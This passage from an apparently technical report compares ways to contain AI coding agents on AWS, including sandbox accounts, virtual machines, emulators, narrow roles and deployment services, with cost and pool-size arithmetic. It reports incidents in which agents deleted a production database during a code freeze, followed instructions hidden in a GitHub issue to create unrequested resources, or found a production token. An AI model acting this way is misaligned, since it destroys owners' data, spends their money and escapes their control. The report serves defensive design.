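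Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, argues that AWS already sells controls that would have caught the overrun, and names batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models. These would have lowered the bill, but none detects overspending. If Amazon had paid half price for every call, the project would still have cost $900,000, nearly five times its budget.

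Amazon's engineers are now working on automatic limits and faster cost tracking. The limits would probably have helped this project more, because faster tracking is useful only if somebody looks at the figures or a program acts on them.

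## Choosing between an account per task, per agent or per team, and cheaper boundaries

A company that gives agents their own accounts can lease a clean account for every task, keep one for each long-lived agent, or let a team of agents share one. For some work, a cheaper boundary stops the same failures, so the agent doesn't need its own account.

### An account for each task, agent or team

Suppose a company has 24 agents in three teams of eight. Each agent carries out five two-hour tasks a day, and the tasks start at random times around the clock. If each task gets an account from a pool, the company spends an hour wiping the account afterward and leaves it empty for another hour so that old sessions expire. An average of five tasks start each hour, and each takes up an account for four hours. By the pool formula, 20 accounts are therefore occupied on average, and a pool of 31 is enough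 about 99% of the time.

| | Account per task | Account per agent | Account per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one failure can destroy | One task's unsaved work, up to two hours of it | Everything the agent has kept from all its tasks | The work of eight agents |
| Whose cost the account number shows | The task's, once the company separates successive leases | The agent's, but not each task's | Only the team's |
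| Accounts to maintain | 31 | 24 | 3 |
| Roles to maintain, at four per account | 124 | 96 | 33, because each team's account has eight agent roles and three shared ones |
| Wait before a task starts | Perhaps up to 15 minutes | None | None |

Giving each task its own account requires only seven more accounts than giving each agent one, because the pool reuses accounts. Most of the extra work is running the leasing software and fixing failed wipes.

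The wait matters more, because if each of the 120 daily tasks waited 15 minutes, the longest that AWS's workshop sandboxes should take, the agents would lose 30 hours a day in total. The program that coordinates the agents can avoid most of this delay by leasing the next account before the current task ends, but this requires a slightly larger pool of accounts.

tianpan.co's *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model*, a post on a personal blog, argues for setting permissions by task. An agent's role tends to accumulate every permission that any of its tasks has ever needed, whereas a single task has a worst case that someone can work out in advance. An agent's account accumulates things too. After a month it may hold a test database, two forgotten roles and a copy of some dataset, and a mistake in today's task can damage or expose all of them.

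An agent whose work has to persist between tasks should keep its own account. For example, an agent that looks after a long-running test system would otherwise waste much of its time rebuilding that system in a new account for every task. Sharing an account makes sense mainly when several agents have to work on the same resources.

A single task can also need more than one account. According to AWS's *Sandbox OU (Experimental)*, some companies give a developer several sandbox accounts to test cross-account roles. An agent doing the same tests would need at least two accounts.

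### Boundaries that need no separate account

#### A virtual machine without cloud credentials

*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes open-source software that gives a coding agent full administrator rights inside a replaceable virtual machine. The user's passwords and main sign-ins stay outside the virtual machine.

A virtual machine holding only the files for the task can stop failures that a separate cloud account doesn't. It wouldn't have contained the production token that the PocketOS agent found. It also has a fixed number of processors, and an agent without cloud credentials can't rent more, so the DN42 agent would have had to scan the network from one machine.

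But a virtual machine doesn't limit what the agent does with a cloud key that somebody gives it. Nagashima also warns that an agent with administrator rights can turn off the firewall inside the machine, and that deleting the machine doesn't revoke tokens stolen from it.

Virtual machines can start much faster than most leases. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes machines that start in between under a second and several seconds and run for up to eight hours. They can reach the internet by default. In AWS's example, each machine also holds AWS credentials, through a role that lets its code read a stored secret. A company that copies the example should make sure the role permits very little else.

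#### A local imitation of cloud services

An emulator is a program that answers a cloud provider's API calls without creating the real resources. AWS released its own, AWS Emulator, on November 11, 2026. According to Sivasubramanian's *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (2026), agents wrote and tested all of it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it imitates more than 200 services and doesn't require an AWS account.

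An agent can start a thousand simulated machines in an emulator without adding to the AWS bill or hitting AWS's rate limits. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), which tests how well language models write infrastructure templates, replaced real AWS with LocalStack's emulator. Network delays and rate limits had often slowed the original version of the test.

Emulators can also keep agents apart. In *Give Every AI Agent Its Own Ephemeral Instance*, a LocalStack tutorial, Mishra (2026) had several agents build different parts of one application at the same time. Each agent deployed its part to its own temporary emulated cloud, so the agents didn't interfere with one another.

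Emulators don't match AWS exactly. In an early test, AWS Emulator passed 66 of 72 checks but had trouble with Terraform (patricet, *AWS Emulator, hands-on*, 2026). AWS warns that the emulator doesn't reproduce production security controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026). An agent could therefore write a role that is far too broad, or one that AWS would refuse, and not find out until later. Another emulator, moto, imitates services' responses but not their delays or request limits (*A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, 2026). A sandbox account exposes these problems because it uses the real services.

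In *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026), agents checked more than 54,000 procedures for Alibaba Cloud's products on the real cloud and found 4,399 confirmed defects, or about one for every 12 procedures. An emulator built from API descriptions would probably have missed many of them. The paper also reports that live testing is expensive, and that a company can't afford to test procedures involving costly machines as often as basic ones.

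An emulator should run inside a virtual machine that has no cloud credentials. If the computer also holds an AWS key, the agent can send the same command to the real AWS by changing the address.

#### A narrow role in a shared account

A separate account keeps an agent away from other accounts' resources, but a narrow role can also limit what the agent does to a resource it has to use. For example, an agent that repairs a production service can be allowed to restart it but not to delete its database. The agent needs only a new session to take on the role, so it hardly has to wait.

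AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends starting with no permissions, adding only what each task requires and issuing credentials for 15 to 60 minutes. AWS also has a tool that drafts a policy from the logs of what a role has done. This works well for an agent that repeats the same job, but a new kind of task has no logs. When the agent is then denied access, people may respond each time by adding permissions without checking whether the agent should have them, which AWS lists as a common mistake.

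A separate account still offers more protection when somebody writes the policy badly, and it keeps the agent from using up production's quotas.

Narrow roles are also weak at limiting spending, though AWS has begun to address this. On December 1, 2026, it announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets an administrator set a dollar limit on AI model use for each user, group or role. Faisal reports that once spending reaches the limit, requests stop before they get to a model. The feature is in a restricted preview, and the limit covers model calls but not machines.

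#### A deployment service

A deployment service accepts requests such as "deploy this version" or "undo the last deployment" and carries them out with its own credentials. The agent holds only a token for the service. *How to Let AI Coding Agents Deploy* (Philogene, 2026) suggests offering agents five actions: creating an environment, deploying, promoting a version, rolling back and reading logs. If every agent has its own token, the service's log shows which agent made each request.

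This prevents an agent from deleting a production database with a direct API call, even when its job is to update production. But an approved action can still deploy harmful code. If the agent deploys a version that erases customer records when it starts, the service may run it. In a sandbox account, the same code would have no customer records to erase. A deployment service also suits experiments poorly, because the agent can use only what the service offers.

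| Boundary | What it stops that an account doesn't | What an account stops that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine without cloud credentials | Finding stray keys on a developer's computer, or renting more machines | Damage to production with a cloud key that someone puts in the machine |
| Emulator | Cloud charges and rate-limit delays | Releasing code that works only in the imitation |
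| Narrow role in a shared account | The wrong action on a resource the agent has to use | Damage from a badly written policy, or exhausted quotas |
| Deployment service | Unapproved API calls in production, and leaked cloud keys | Harm to real data from an approved but faulty deployment |

### The case for each approach

InfoQ advises giving each agent workload a dedicated account. It bases this advice on the DN42 bill and the $14,000 key theft, and argues that existing controls would have blocked both. The argument is more convincing for DN42's large machines than for the stolen keys, which would still have worked for any permitted model. InfoQ also doesn't weigh the work of maintaining the accounts. Because a workload can include many tasks, InfoQ's advice is closer to an account per agent than to an account per task.

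AWS's guidance for agents relies mainly on narrow roles and policies. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that the limits have to sit outside the agent, because hidden instructions in something the agent reads can override the rules in its prompt. This approach is compatible with separate accounts. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends keeping production apart from other work, and AWS's advice on agents includes service control policies (SCPs) that cover all the agents' accounts. AWS sells AgentCore, a service for running agents that includes many of the controls it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

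Some vendors would give agents no cloud credentials at all. An article by Philogene, the chief executive of Qovery, describes an unnamed company whose technology chief gave Claude Code an AWS key. Two weeks later, the agent followed instructions hidden in a GitHub issue and began creating resources that nobody had requested. The log recorded every action under one role, so nobody could tell which task was responsible. Qovery sells a deployment service, and the article's comparison of deployment tools begins with it.

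Readers can't check that story, but the main argument, that an agent can't leak a cloud key it never had, holds no matter who makes it. Even with a deployment service such as Qovery, which runs inside the customer's own cloud account or cluster, the customer still has to decide whether the agents' test environments share an account with production.

Neagle (2026) says in *AWS Emulator is here. Here’s what LocalStack users need to know* that AWS's free emulator doesn't replace LocalStack's product. LocalStack has a similar interest in emulators, so one would expect it to make this claim.

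Much of the disagreement arises because companies can list some agents' actions in advance but not others'. A narrow role or a deployment service fits well when the actions are known, as with routine deployments. An agent running experiments needs broad permissions because its actions can't be listed in advance, and an empty account is the safest place to grant them.

### Forty agents at one company

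A hypothetical company has 40 agents that work ten hours a day. Of these, 22 only run tests, 12 try out infrastructure code and 6 repair production. The workloads below are invented, but the prices and cleanup times are consistent with the earlier examples.

#### The 22 agents that run tests

These agents each run ten half-hour jobs a day, 220 in total. They work in virtual machines with AWS Emulator and no cloud credentials. A program outside each machine shuts it down within an hour. Each machine has two processors at 4.5 cents an hour each, so a job can cost up to 9 cents, and a normal day's 110 hours cost about $9.90.

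Leasing an account for every job would be wasteful. Each half-hour job would occupy an account for two and a half hours, including the wipe and the wait, so the group would need 55 accounts on average. If only 12 jobs a day involve something the emulator can't imitate, those jobs can borrow accounts from the pool the company needs anyway for its infrastructure work.

#### The 12 agents that try out infrastructure code

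These agents need real AWS services and broad permissions, so each task gets a clean account for two hours. Each agent runs four tasks a day, for a daily total of 48 tasks across all agents. Four of those 48 tasks test access between accounts, so each needs a second account.

Billing data would arrive too late to stop a two-hour lease, so the company uses quotas and an SCP to keep each account's spending below about $5 an hour. Two hours of work and an hour of wiping can then cost at most $15, which the company sets as the budget for each lease. If a wipe took its maximum of 12 hours, the total could reach $70, so the leasing program should stop all machines before the wipe begins.

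The pool also has to serve the other two groups:

| Use | Leases per day |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure tasks | 48 |
| Second accounts for tests between accounts | 4 |
| Test jobs that the emulator can't handle | 12 |
| Rehearsals of production repairs | 6 |
| **Total** | **70** |

This is seven leases an hour over a ten-hour day. Each lease occupies an account for four hours, so 28 accounts are in use on average, and a pool of 41 would be enough about 99% of the time. If 2% of wipes fail and each takes two days to fix, about three accounts are out of use at any time, so the pool needs 44.

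The pool would cost $1,050 a day if every lease reached its $15 limit, but about $50 if each lease used a single eight-processor machine at $0.36 an hour.

The company could instead give each of these 12 agents a permanent account and use a pool of 16 for everything else. That would reduce the total from 44 accounts to 28, but the company would still have to run the leasing software, and one task's mistakes could damage the next task's work. Having fewer accounts is probably not worth these drawbacks.

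#### The 6 agents that repair production

Each of these agents handles one repair a day. It investigates with a read-only role in production, then builds and tests the fix in a leased account. A deployment service makes the change. The agent can use it to restart a service or undo a deployment, but a person has to approve any new code. The deployment service offers no way to delete a database or change permissions.

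The agent's sessions last an hour, and the broker stops renewing them after four hours. The company can't freeze or wipe production when a repair goes over budget, so it limits the repair itself. The agent can add up to ten machines at $0.36 an hour each, and the deployment service removes them after four hours unless a person keeps them. Ten machines for four hours cost $14.40, so a $15 budget covers them.

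#### The total

| Group | Boundary | Lease | Budget | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 agents running tests | Virtual machine with an emulator and no cloud credentials | One hour | $0.09 per job | 1 to host the machines |
| 12 agents trying out infrastructure code | A sandbox account per task | Two hours | $15 per lease | 44, shared with the other groups |
| 6 agents repairing production | Read-only role and a deployment service | One-hour sessions, four hours in total | $15 of extra machines per repair | 2, for the deployment service and backups |
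| Shared systems | No agent access | None | None | 1 for the leasing software and the broker |

The company needs 48 new accounts on top of its production accounts. Nearly all of them are in the pool, so the total depends mainly on how many tasks need real AWS and how long the accounts take to clean.

### When the job is to change production

A sandbox account can't protect production from an agent whose job is to change it. The agent can test a change in the sandbox first, but the change eventually has to reach the live system.

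In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database during a code freeze. According to tianpan.co, the agent had permission for every destructive command it ran. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect production when the agent is meant to be doing development work. The planning mode is more useful when someone wants to change production, because a person can read the plan before anything happens.

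AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on changes to high-value production data, but warns that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them automatically. If each of the six daily repairs involved 20 changes and the agents asked about every one, someone would have to make 120 decisions a day, which would take four hours at two minutes each. Reviewing one complete plan per repair would reduce this to six decisions, each with enough context to judge whether the repair makes sense.

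AWS suggests expanding an agent's freedom one type of operation at a time, based on records of what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened. This can take a lot of evidence. If an agent has made n restarts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so after 100 restarts the rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 restarts without a failure, or 50 days at six a day. A new version of the model could behave differently, so the company should then start counting again.

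Another option is to block particular actions in production. AWS Greenlight, released in preview on December 1, 2026, turns a company's plain-language rules into formal ones and enforces them outside the agent. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that Greenlight uses mathematical proofs to show that an agent can't break the rules in any situation. The proof covers only what the rules forbid, so a rule against deleting the customer database wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting every record in it. Such rules also can't show that a repair is the right one.

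Code written in a sandbox can also cause harm outside it. AWS notes that an agent in an isolated virtual machine may still write a function with far too many permissions. The function does little harm there but becomes dangerous once somebody deploys it.

Separate accounts have a similar limit in security testing. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* explains that an agent trying out attacks on a copy of a company's system will send real emails if an attack tells it to. A separate account protects the production database from the test, but customers will still get the emails unless the company replaces the mail service with an imitation.
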